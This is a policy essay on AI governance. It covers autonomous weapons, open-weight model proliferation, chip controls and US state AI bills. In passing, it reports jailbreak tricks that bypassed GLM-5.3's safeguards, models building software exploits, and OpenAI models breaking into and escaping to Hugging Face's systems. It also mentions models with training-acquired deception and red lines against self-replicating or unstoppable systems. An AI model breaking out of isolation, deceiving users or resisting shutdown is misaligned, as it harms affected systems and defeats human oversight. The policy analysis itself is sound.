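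The states that want a treaty could negotiate one without Russia and the United States, as opponents of landmines did with the Ottawa Treaty. A similar treaty might stigmatize autonomous weapons, though it would not bind the countries best able to build them.

### Human control of nuclear launches

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a statement on human control of nuclear weapons. The statement was political, with no means of checking compliance, and it has not led to a treaty.

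The two leaders probably gave up little by agreeing to this. Neither had to abandon a weapon or a research programme, and neither has an obvious reason to hand his most important power to a machine. Armies already fighting with drones would have to give up much more under rules on their use.

The statement also sets no limit on how far AI may shape what a leader believes when deciding. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A president who has a few minutes to respond to an AI's confident warning still formally controls the decision. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022 to keep humans involved in all actions "critical to informing" or carrying out a decision on nuclear use. Russia did not join either statement.

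### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what nobody may use it for, and to enforce the agreement. The organisers left the exact lines to governments but published examples, some of which limit how people may use AI while others limit what AI systems may be capable of.

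| Example of a red line | What it limits | How a breach might come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Giving AI authority over nuclear launches | Use | A defector, or an inquiry after a launch |
| Killing people with weapons outside meaningful human control | Use | Captured software or military records |
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | Use | Leaks and lawsuits |
| Passing off an AI as a human | Use | Complaints from the people deceived |
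| Releasing uncontrolled agents that can attack vital infrastructure | Ability, at release | Tests before release, or an attack |
| Deploying systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction | Ability, at release | Tests before release |
| Systems that copy or greatly improve themselves without permission | Ability, from development on | Inspections and tests at the developer |
| Systems that nobody can shut down at once | Ability, from development on | Shutdown tests at the developer |

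Limits on a model's abilities have a practical advantage, because inspectors can test a model before it hurts anyone, and only a few companies make the most capable models. But tests can miss an ability, and people have to agree on how much ability is too much. For example, a model that explains how a virus spreads helps weapon-makers somewhat but helps doctors much more.

Enforcing limits on use requires finding out what a model's users are doing, rather than measuring the model's abilities. In the first three examples, the likely offenders are states, which can keep the evidence classified. The call's deadline is now weeks away, and the Geneva outcome suggests that governments will miss it, at least for weapons.

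### The five questions for military AI

A breach of a rule on autonomous weapons would be very hard to prove. The same drone can fly under a pilot's control or choose its own target, and the difference may be a software setting. Investigators can find tear gas in a grenade, but a wrecked drone may not show whether a person approved the strike. Governments can also hide surveillance for a long time. Americans learned that the National Security Agency was collecting their phone records in bulk only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013.

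A Pentagon contract for a frontier model would at least involve a short list of possible suppliers. Many more states and armed groups can build an autonomous drone, which needs only a small computer and modest software. At the other extreme, rules on nuclear launch decisions concern only nine governments.

A country could gain a lot by breaking a rule on autonomous weapons. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that finds its own target can carry on without that link. If one side in a war starts to use such drones, the other will probably follow. A government that carries out mass surveillance of its own citizens doesn't even have to fear that they will do the same to it, so courts, legislatures and the press have to restrain it instead.

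Autonomous weapons do most of their harm in use, although a test can go wrong. Surveillance can do harm before officials act on what it collects, because people who think the state is watching them may stop speaking freely. AI that informs nuclear decisions could be dangerous because of a fault that developers missed in testing, and a rule about who makes the final decision would not remove that fault.

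An army can switch a drone's autonomous mode off or back on with a software update. A supplier has even less power to undo a breach, because it cannot disable the copies it has delivered. When Hegseth banned Claude, the Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to remove it.

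## Open-weight models and the spread of capabilities

When the Pentagon dropped Claude, everyone involved knew who had the model and who had supplied it. Rules on use depend on this kind of knowledge, because somebody has to find the people who misuse a capability and then punish them or cut off their access. This becomes harder as the capability spreads. In April 2026, only partners chosen by Anthropic could use Mythos Preview, which can turn a software flaw into a working attack by itself. In August, the Beijing company Z.ai published GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with a similar ability that anyone with enough computing power can run.

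### Why useful and harmful abilities come together

In 2021, a small drug-discovery company showed how easily a medical tool can be made dangerous. Its program generated molecules and scored each one, adding points for a predicted medical effect and subtracting them for predicted toxicity. For a conference on arms control, the company's researchers reversed the toxicity scoring so that the program favored toxic molecules. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000, including the nerve agent VX and thousands of similar molecules that it predicted to be even more toxic. According to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, the researchers used public data. They published the result in 2022 as a warning.

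Nobody made the molecules that the program predicted to be toxic, so nobody knows whether the predictions were right. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer-aided drug design, therefore concludes only that such a program is easy to redirect towards finding poisons. A poisoner might not gain much from it. Chemists had known about sarin for decades when Aum Shinrikyo killed people with it, and the hard part was finding the ingredients, equipment and skill to make it. But a program that can recognise toxic molecules well enough to avoid them can also search for them, so a company that sells one for drug design is also selling a tool for finding poisons.

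General-purpose models have the same problem with software. A programmer who understands code well enough to repair it can often see how to break it, and this seems to be true of models too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, scored both abilities in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It had models rewrite software tools in another programming language, build attacks from 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome, and solve 285 hacking puzzles.

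| Model | Rewriting software (%) | Building attacks (%) | Hacking puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7 | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.7 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Mythos Preview | 80.1 | 57.2 | 65.6 |

Of the four models, those that were better at rewriting software were also better at building attacks. Four models are too few to prove that one skill produces the other, and the match is loose, since GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos at rewriting software but well behind it at building attacks. Still, it looks hard to make a first-rate programming assistant that can't also help a hacker. That is a good argument for regulating use rather than training, but a weaker one if the government can't enforce rules on the users.

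### How a capability leaves its developer

Capabilities spread most simply when a developer publishes a model's weights. The strongest open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, though OpenAI and Google have published smaller ones. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users and improve the model's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer permanently loses these abilities when it publishes the weights, because people can copy the model to private machines and remove its safeguards.

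AISI also gives reasons to want open weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to anyone. Researchers can study the model's internal workings, which helps some kinds of safety research. No supplier can alter or withdraw the model, which would appeal to any government that shares the Pentagon's worries about Anthropic.

The safeguards on these models are often weak to begin with. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack without a stated bad purpose. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple tricks got past the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same tricks never worked on Claude. They published these results on the website of Anthropic,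 which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but government testers found much the same in another Chinese model. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting attacks.

Developers can attach a licence to published weights. Under Kimi K3's licence, some businesses that sell access to the model must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and large products must display its branding, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. These conditions don't apply to internal use. Even a strict licence would do little to stop criminals, since Moonshot cannot see what they do with their copies.

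Even if a developer keeps its model's weights private, a competitor can copy some of the model's abilities by training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that small open-weight models became much better at mathematics after training on about 800,000 examples prepared with its larger R1 model.

DeepSeek was copying its own model, but companies also copy each other's models. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI told Congress that month that DeepSeek was distilling American models. Anthropic and OpenAI lose business to the copies, so they have a reason to stress the problem. The number of exchanges also does not show how much ability the copies gained.

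Distillation may transfer some abilities better than others. In 41 attack-building tasks set by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. This may be because a distilled model learns only from the answers it sees, and American companies block many answers about hacking or keep their best hacking models from the public. If so, limits on release also slow distillation.

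Stealing a model's weights would transfer all its capabilities at once. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each a full copy would fit on an ordinary portable drive. In 2024 the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. There is little public evidence, however, that anyone has stolen a frontier model. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets, but the secrets concerned Google's AI chips and data centres. The lack of known cases may mean that theft is rare or that victims don't notice or report it. Thieves also have less to gain when they can legally download a model that is only a few months behind.

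Finally, other companies can develop the same capability themselves. Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. By October, Google was also close to the leaders, at least on a general index of ability, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. Withholding a dangerous model therefore makes the public safer only until a less careful company builds its own.

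### Filtering the training data

Since nobody can enforce safeguards on a downloaded model, some researchers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models performed poorly on that subject but as well as unfiltered models on others. Further training on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of the kind of text that had been removed did not restore the knowledge. But the models could still use the information if it was included in their input, for example by a search tool.

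Anthropic tried a similar filter in 2025 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On a test of harmful knowledge, it reduced a model's advantage over guessing by about a third.

These results are promising, but O'Brien's models were far smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger model might infer more of what the filter removed. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* considers a similar measure for programs that design molecules. It distinguishes between laypeople, small committed groups like Aum Shinrikyo, and states, and warns that states may be able to rebuild the missing data. A filter could still make a large difference against laypeople and small groups.

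Filtering training data probably suits biology better than hacking. Few customers need a model that can explain how to enhance a virus, but removing everything useful to a hacker would also remove much of what programmers need. Only the developer can do the filtering, and it must happen before or during training, so requiring it would limit development. A government that left development entirely free could not impose that requirement, but it could bar companies from publishing models trained without filtering.

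### How long the delay lasts

Even if a capability will spread, a government or company may have some time to prepare. Epoch AI has measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind, using an index that combines many tests of ability into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points. The lag rose to six months when the open-weight model had to score higher than the older model. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months using the first, more lenient standard.

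The gap in points shows how much better the leading model is, and the gap in months shows how long others take to match it. If the best score rises by 14 points a year, an open-weight model that is 7 points behind trails by about six months. If progress doubled to 28 points a year, the same 7 points would be a gap of only three months. Real scores rise in jumps, so this calculation is only approximate. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 three days after Kimi K2.6 came out.

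Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the most recent estimate for hacking, compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. In July, AISI had found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap was four months on short tasks and nearly seven on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

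The true delay may be longer than most of these figures. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison using 17 tests, found a delay of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Outsiders also cannot measure the delay behind the leading companies' unreleased models, which include some of their best.

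But an average can hide a sudden change. AISI warned in July that it could not tell whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos's jump. Kimi K3 failed to build a complete attack that month, but GLM-5.3 could build one in August. Plans based on Kimi K3's results would have been outdated within a few weeks.

Downloadable abilities also become cheap to use. AISI paid about $85 for each attempt at the simulated network attack with Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $46 for GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. The largest open-weight models still need expensive servers, but people can rent those by the hour.

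### What half a year allows

Six months is long enough to repair a lot of software. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important programs while few outsiders had access to it.

But finding a flaw protects users only once they install the repair, and publishing the repair can help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this on Firefox, a web browser with 200 million users. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, publishes code changes before users receive them in an update. GLM-5.3 identified the flaws from these changes and built attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each. A victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files and steal passwords. The delay between publishing a repair and releasing the update therefore matters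 as much as the delay between models, and a software company can shorten the first without anyone's permission.

Other defences take much longer. A hospital may run equipment whose maker no longer supplies updates. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed extraordinarily fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval. The UN talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for twelve years. If a model made it much easier to design a pathogen, half a year would not be enough to develop a vaccine, let alone negotiate a treaty.

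Governments could gain time by restricting the release of model weights, a rule that would apply to only a few companies. So far they have mostly not done this. The White House set up a voluntary review of closed models for hacking risks in 2026, but it did not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An American rule would not bind Chinese developers such as Z.ai or Moonshot. China's government could bind them. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that policy analysts thought the government might soon change its rules, weighing security risks against an open-weight strategy that had served its AI industry well. If either country acted alone, users could turn to the other's models.

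### Control of chips

Because so few companies make the most advanced AI chips, the United States has been able to restrict their sale to China since 2022. Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that such controls can delay competitors but cannot stop a technology from spreading. They also expect countries to need fewer of these chips if slightly older open-weight models are good enough for most commercial, criminal and military uses.

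*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) adds a technical reason to doubt chip controls, which work best when progress comes from larger pretraining runs. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. If larger runs stop improving models much, for example because suitable text runs out, companies will turn to better methods or let models reason for longer before answering. The leading companies would then need fewer chips for pretraining, chips would become cheaper, and more companies could reach the level of capability that pretraining allows. Governments would have to monitor many developers instead of a few chip buyers.

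Caputo also gives reasons chips might stay important. A model that reasons for longer uses more computing power for each answer. Companies can use existing models to generate new training data, which also takes chips. If AI systems do the research, a company with more chips can run more of them. This part of the argument has become stronger since early 2025, because reasoning models now lead the field and the largest companies have kept buying chips.

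The evidence on how much the controls achieve is mixed. The United States has received 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10% (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Yet Chinese developers have stayed within about half a year of the leaders on most measures. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored only about two points lower, less than six months later. Without the controls, Chinese companies might have caught up completely, or they might have put less effort into efficient methods, and we can't tell which from these figures.

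Political decisions have also weakened export controls on chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew a system that would have limited chip exports to most of the world, and in December 2025 the president said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. Controls still help against some threats, because a state with fewer chips can train fewer large models and run fewer copies of them, but they do little to stop a criminal who needs only $1,000 worth of computing power.

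### Strengthening society's defences

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, assume that highly capable models will remain widely available. They want a broad set of defences, of which making models safe is only one. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand misuse and recover from it, the most neglected. They also think that the speed at which AI transforms society depends more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the models can do, which would leave institutions some time to adapt.

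Resilience has a large advantage over a rule on use, because it does not require anyone to identify the attacker. A patched browser resists attacks from a teenager, a criminal gang or a foreign army. Resilience can also target the steps of an attack that remain easy to control. Someone with a design for a poison still needs ingredients and perhaps a company to make it, and governments can license and inspect chemical suppliers even if they cannot find every copy of a model.

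Open-weight models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot adapt that quickly.

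Events in October 2026 gave both of them some support. Researchers disclosed so many serious flaws in widely used software that people began to call the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his position on open models in response. He cites a report that emergency security teams were strained, but takes the strain as a sign that the system was working, because more people and money were going into repairs. He expects the rise in discovered flaws to take a long time to level off. It is unclear how much of the trouble came from open-weight models.

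For software, resilience is probably the best available answer, and the head start from a limited release makes it more effective. But Papadatos is right about speed. A six-month delay helps organisations that can install repairs in that time, and many hospitals, water companies and small firms will need money or outside help to do so. Biology is harder because protecting people takes more than downloading a repair. If resilience there takes years to build, governments have a stronger reason to limit which biological abilities developers put into a model.

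### The five questions for models that spread

When a company publishes its weights, the release is public. Distillation is harder to detect because each exchange can look like ordinary use, and Anthropic could describe the campaigns against Claude only after finding a pattern across thousands of accounts. Theft can also go unnoticed because copying the weights leaves the original in place. When someone runs a private copy, the developer has no record of what it does, and anyone attacked with it sees only the attack.

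A handful of companies can train and publish a model near the frontier. Once one does, anyone who can rent a suitable server could misuse it, and later so could many people with a good home computer. A government that wants to deal with only a few parties therefore has to act before publication.

Publishing a strong model can pay very well. According to CAISI, Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and about $65 billion by mid-July, while it was giving away the weights of its best model. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, but a ban on publication would threaten a successful business. Distillation also saves developers some of the cost of research, and criminals profit from what they steal.

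Publishing a model's weights does not itself injure anyone, so a law that applies only to harmful use cannot be enforced until the first attack. Accidents can happen before then, as the escape of OpenAI's models showed, and people who download a similar model may run it without any isolation.

Nobody can recall published weights, but defenders can make an old model less dangerous by repairing the software flaws that people could use it to exploit, and better models may help them find the remaining ones. However, if someone had learned from a model how to make a pathogen, no later repair could take that knowledge away.

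## Two American state bills, one on models and one on uses

A law on making AI models has to cover far fewer people than a law on using them. American state legislators have drafted both kinds. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have regulated developers of very large models, but the governor vetoed it. That December a Texas legislator filed HB 1709, which would have regulated the use of AI in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters, and dropped it three months later. Both bills are detailed enough to be used to test arguments that people usually make in general terms.

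The bills were aimed at different harms. California's concerned catastrophes, and Texas's concerned discrimination, so neither could have replaced the other.

### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill applied to any model whose training used a total of more than 10^26 operations, such as additions and multiplications, and cost more than $100 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A computer performing a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to reach that total.

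Wiener added the cost test after critics pointed out that computing gets cheaper and ordinary models would eventually pass 10^26 operations. Suppose 10^26 operations cost $100 million and the price then halves. A developer could perform almost twice as many operations before the law applied. The cost test kept the law from spreading to small companies, but it also exempted any developer that found a way to train a powerful model for less than $100 million.

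The bill required a covered developer to write, publish and follow a safety plan and to submit to yearly audits, according to Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047*. The developer also had to remain able to shut the model down. It had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and the state's attorney general could sue if it failed to do so. If there was an unreasonable risk of such a harm, the California Legislature's *SB 1047* barred the developer from releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and testing. Whether the bill applied depended on a property of the model, but the duties covered development, internal use and release.

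Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in a risky setting.

### The trouble with counting computation

OpenAI released o1-mini that same month, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision. It was a small version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason through a problem before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and coding matters for hacking. Yet OpenAI almost certainly trained it with fewer than 10^26 operations.

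The trigger was based on the assumption that a model's ability depends mainly on the computation used to train it. A reasoning model also improves when it has longer to work on a question, but the trigger didn't count that computation because it takes place after training. A model could be mediocre with a few seconds per question and formidable with an hour, with no change in its legal status. A hundred small models working on parts of one task could also stay below the threshold, however capable they were together.

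Even the total computation used in training has become hard to define. Pretraining once took about 99% of it, but by 2025 observers thought the later stages took 10% to 20%. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation that produces artificial training data, or a run that crashed and had to restart. If a model keeps learning after its release, running it might count as training too. States could answer these questions differently, and a company near the threshold would have a reason to pick the most convenient counting method.

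This is a good argument against relying on computation alone, but nobody showed that o1-mini could help cause mass casualties, so the bill would have missed a model that was capable but perhaps not dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the most powerful models to pass any threshold set today. The threshold would then cover many models well behind the frontier, unless a regulator kept raising it.

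### Texas's HB 1709

Representative Giovanni Capriglione's bill would have outlawed some uses of AI and regulated many others. It covered developers, distributors and deployers (organisations that use someone else's AI model in their own products or decisions). They would have had to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any AI system that made decisions with a "material impact" on a person's access to, or the terms of, a job, a loan, insurance, health care or similar services. Small businesses would have been exempt.

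Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly object that the bill treated many small steps on the way to a decision as decisions themselves. Suppose a supermarket chain advertises for a store manager on social media. The site's algorithm chooses who sees the advert, and people who never see it are unlikely to apply. The algorithm has affected their access to a job, and the chain is using it to recruit, so the chain might have to write a plan and an assessment for a system it did not build and cannot inspect. The same could happen if a manager asked a chatbot to help with the job description and it changed the wording enough to matter.

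A court might have avoided this result. The bill, as quoted in Meyer's *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* (2025), applied to AI that was "a substantial factor to a consequential decision", and a judge could have found that showing an advert was too remote from hiring anyone. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, but a company would have had to risk a court ruling the other way.

But the worry behind the rule was reasonable. In 2022 Meta agreed to change how it delivered housing adverts to settle a US Justice Department claim that its algorithms discriminated. That case suggests the duty belongs with the platform, which can examine its own algorithm. It also shows that an old law on housing discrimination could apply to a new technology.

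In March 2025 Capriglione replaced HB 1709 with a much lighter bill, HB 149, which became law in June. The law set up an AI council and a programme for testing AI systems, according to AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025).

### The argument for punishing the act

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argues against regulating development. If someone hurts a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not tell factories how to make hammers. Fraud, discrimination and unfair trading are illegal whether or not the offender uses AI. A rule on how engineers build models does not affect a fraudster, but training prosecutors to handle AI cases might. Perault adds that the United States did not regulate the protocols underlying the internet and email, and that rules on models would favour large companies, which can afford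 the lawyers.

Perault works for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. Rules on development could cost those start-ups money, whereas a law against fraud costs an honest start-up nothing. But people without that interest have made similar arguments. In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a judge and law professor, compared the study of internet law to a course on the "law of the horse". He argued that the general law of contracts and injuries is a better way to handle cases about horse sales and kicks. Lawrence Lessig, another law professor, replied in 1999 that software design itself controls what people can do, so lawmakers who ignore it give up one of their best tools.

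In 2024, before he wrote with Ramakrishnan, Dean Ball distinguished rules on models, rules on particular uses of AI, and rules on conduct that apply whatever tool a person uses. He favoured rules on conduct in that essay, Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*. The EU AI Act's restriction on AI that guesses people's moods from their faces at work is a rule on use, because a person may still do the same to a colleague. Perault's title mentions use, but his argument about the hammer concerns conduct. HB 1709 was a rule on use that required paperwork from people who had harmed nobody, so its faults do not count against Perault's argument.

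Perault's history is selective. The American government approves aircraft designs, medicines and nuclear reactors before anyone may sell or run them, because a failure can kill many people before a court hears a case. His point about small firms also applies poorly to SB 1047, since few start-ups can spend $100 million on training one model. The bill could still have hurt them indirectly by discouraging large developers from publishing weights that start-ups build on.

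### Dangers that users cannot see

Ball and Ramakrishnan give three main arguments against regulating only use. First, lawmakers cannot list in advance what people will do with a general-purpose technology. Second, rules on use burden far more people than rules on a few developers. Third, rules on use discourage experimentation. They cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that economies gain most from a new technology when many people experiment with it. They argue that if every experiment needs an impact assessment, senior managers will take over the choice of tools, and some companies will not bother with AI.

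Both replies work well against HB 1709 but poorly against laws on conduct. A ban on fraud, for example, does not need to list the ways to commit fraud, and it does not require anyone to fill out forms.

Their third reply, that users cannot detect a tendency to deceive that a model picked up in training, applies to both, and the users might even be the victims. No customer had misused the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems, either. Perault could answer that the law can also punish a careless developer. That would give companies a reason to be careful, but they would pay damages only after the harm, and no company could fully compensate the victims of a pandemic. The argument for leaving development free is therefore strongest for ordinary crimes with a human culprit and weakest for the catastrophes that SB 1047 was about.

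### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan's alternative is entity-based regulation, which would apply to companies that spend above a threshold on general-purpose AI research. Their illustrative threshold is $1 billion, either spent in the previous calendar year or planned for the current one. A company above it would have duties covering all its models, as well as its security, staff vetting and internal use. It might have to report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found. Nobody would then need to decide whether an updated model was legally a new one.

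They leave open how heavy the duties should be. A law with this trigger could require only disclosure, or it could add independent auditors and a chief risk officer who reports to the board. At its strictest, it could copy the constant inspections of nuclear power plants. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) instead proposes a voluntary scheme. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

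The $1 billion spending trigger would have covered o1-mini, which the computation threshold missed. OpenAI was spending more than that in 2024, so the law would have applied however little computation the model took. The trigger also does not apply to start-ups, and legislators can understand a spending figure more easily than a count of operations.

It would not end arguments over how to count spending, though. A company that uses the same chips for research and for serving customers would have to divide their cost between the two. The draft clause covers research aimed at abilities comparable to "typical human cognition", a phrase lawyers could easily dispute. A company could also split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few frontier developers, such a split would be obvious.

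A more serious problem is that dangerous abilities spread to companies that spend less. A developer such as Moonshot, which came close to GPT-5 with far less computation, might stay under the $1 billion threshold, and as a Chinese company it would be beyond an American state's reach anyway. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They think a world where dangerous abilities spread this way would need heavy investment in society's defences, and that strict rules on possessing or using models would threaten personal liberty.

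The trigger therefore suits dangers that appear first at the leading companies, including those from internal use. Legislators could also combine it with a computation test, as California did in 2025 when it added a revenue threshold to a later bill on frontier developers.

### Constitutional limits

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and software is partly a kind of speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine how far this would limit a government that wanted to license models or keep AI research secret. They favour restricting dangerous models and think a careful law could survive a First Amendment challenge.

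In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal court agreed that his source code was speech, since other researchers could read and discuss it. The appeals court declined to extend this to object code, the version that only a machine reads. Mark and Scher think a model's weights are closer to object code, because nobody expresses an idea by choosing trillions of numbers. Training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, are probably protected. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question is still open.

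If releasing a model counts as speech, a licensing system is a prior restraint, a restriction that applies before anyone has spoken. Courts can accept this if the law sets clear standards, the agency decides promptly, the applicant can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. They are stricter when a rule depends on what the speech is about. A test of whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon probably does, so the government would have to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts little more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher consider a 2010 ruling a useful precedent because it let the government forbid training terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without proving that an attack was imminent.

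Secrecy for research would be harder to defend. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such a ban. Mark and Scher take the standard from that case to be "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a judge did block a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. Judges already knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas a government that wanted to suppress a paper on AI training would have to rely largely on predictions.

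Congress would also have to explicitly authorise a federal licensing agency, and ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI. SB 1047 avoided some of these problems because it did not require a licence. A developer could release a model on its own judgement and defend that judgement in court.

Rules on use have also faced constitutional challenges. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Minnesota in July 2026 over a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people. It argued that the ban restricts speech based on its content. In September, a judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, and the company appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

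### What became of Colorado's law

The Colorado AI Act, passed in 2024, resembled HB 1709. It required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to guard against discrimination, with risk management programmes and impact assessments. Businesses objected to the burden, and legislators postponed its start to 30 June 2026.

On 9 April 2026 xAI sued to stop the act, arguing that it would force developers to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems" (Bloomberg Law, *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law*, 2026). The Justice Department joined the case, objecting that the law required companies to prevent unintentional discrimination but permitted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Legislators introduced a replacement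 four days later, the governor signed it on 14 May, and the original act never took effect.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies when software that processes personal data "materially influences" a decision about someone's job, home, loan, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. This means the software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. For example, a landlord who uses a program to score would-be tenants must tell applicants beforehand. If the score contributes to a rejection, the landlord has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the program played. The applicant can then correct a false eviction record, though not the score itself, and can ask for a person to reconsider the decision where this is commercially reasonable.

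This law drops the impact assessments and excludes advertising, so the supermarket chain could post its job without any paperwork. It also excludes tools that only help draft text for human review. Colorado's narrower definitions avoided much of what Ball and Ramakrishnan disliked in HB 1709. The law is broader than the Texas bill in one respect, because it has no exemption for small organisations and also covers charities, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*.

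The new duties begin on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays them. In October the state was still revising the detailed rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least another year after the final rules appear (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". More than two years after Colorado passed its first AI law, no company has had to obey either version.

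### The five questions for the two bills

A rejected tenant cannot tell from the rejection that a program scored her, so a breach of a rule on use may never be discovered. Colorado's notices partly solve this, but a landlord who hides the program will not send one. Under SB 1047, auditors and the attorney general could have checked whether a developer followed its safety plan, but they would have found it harder to judge whether the plan was good enough.

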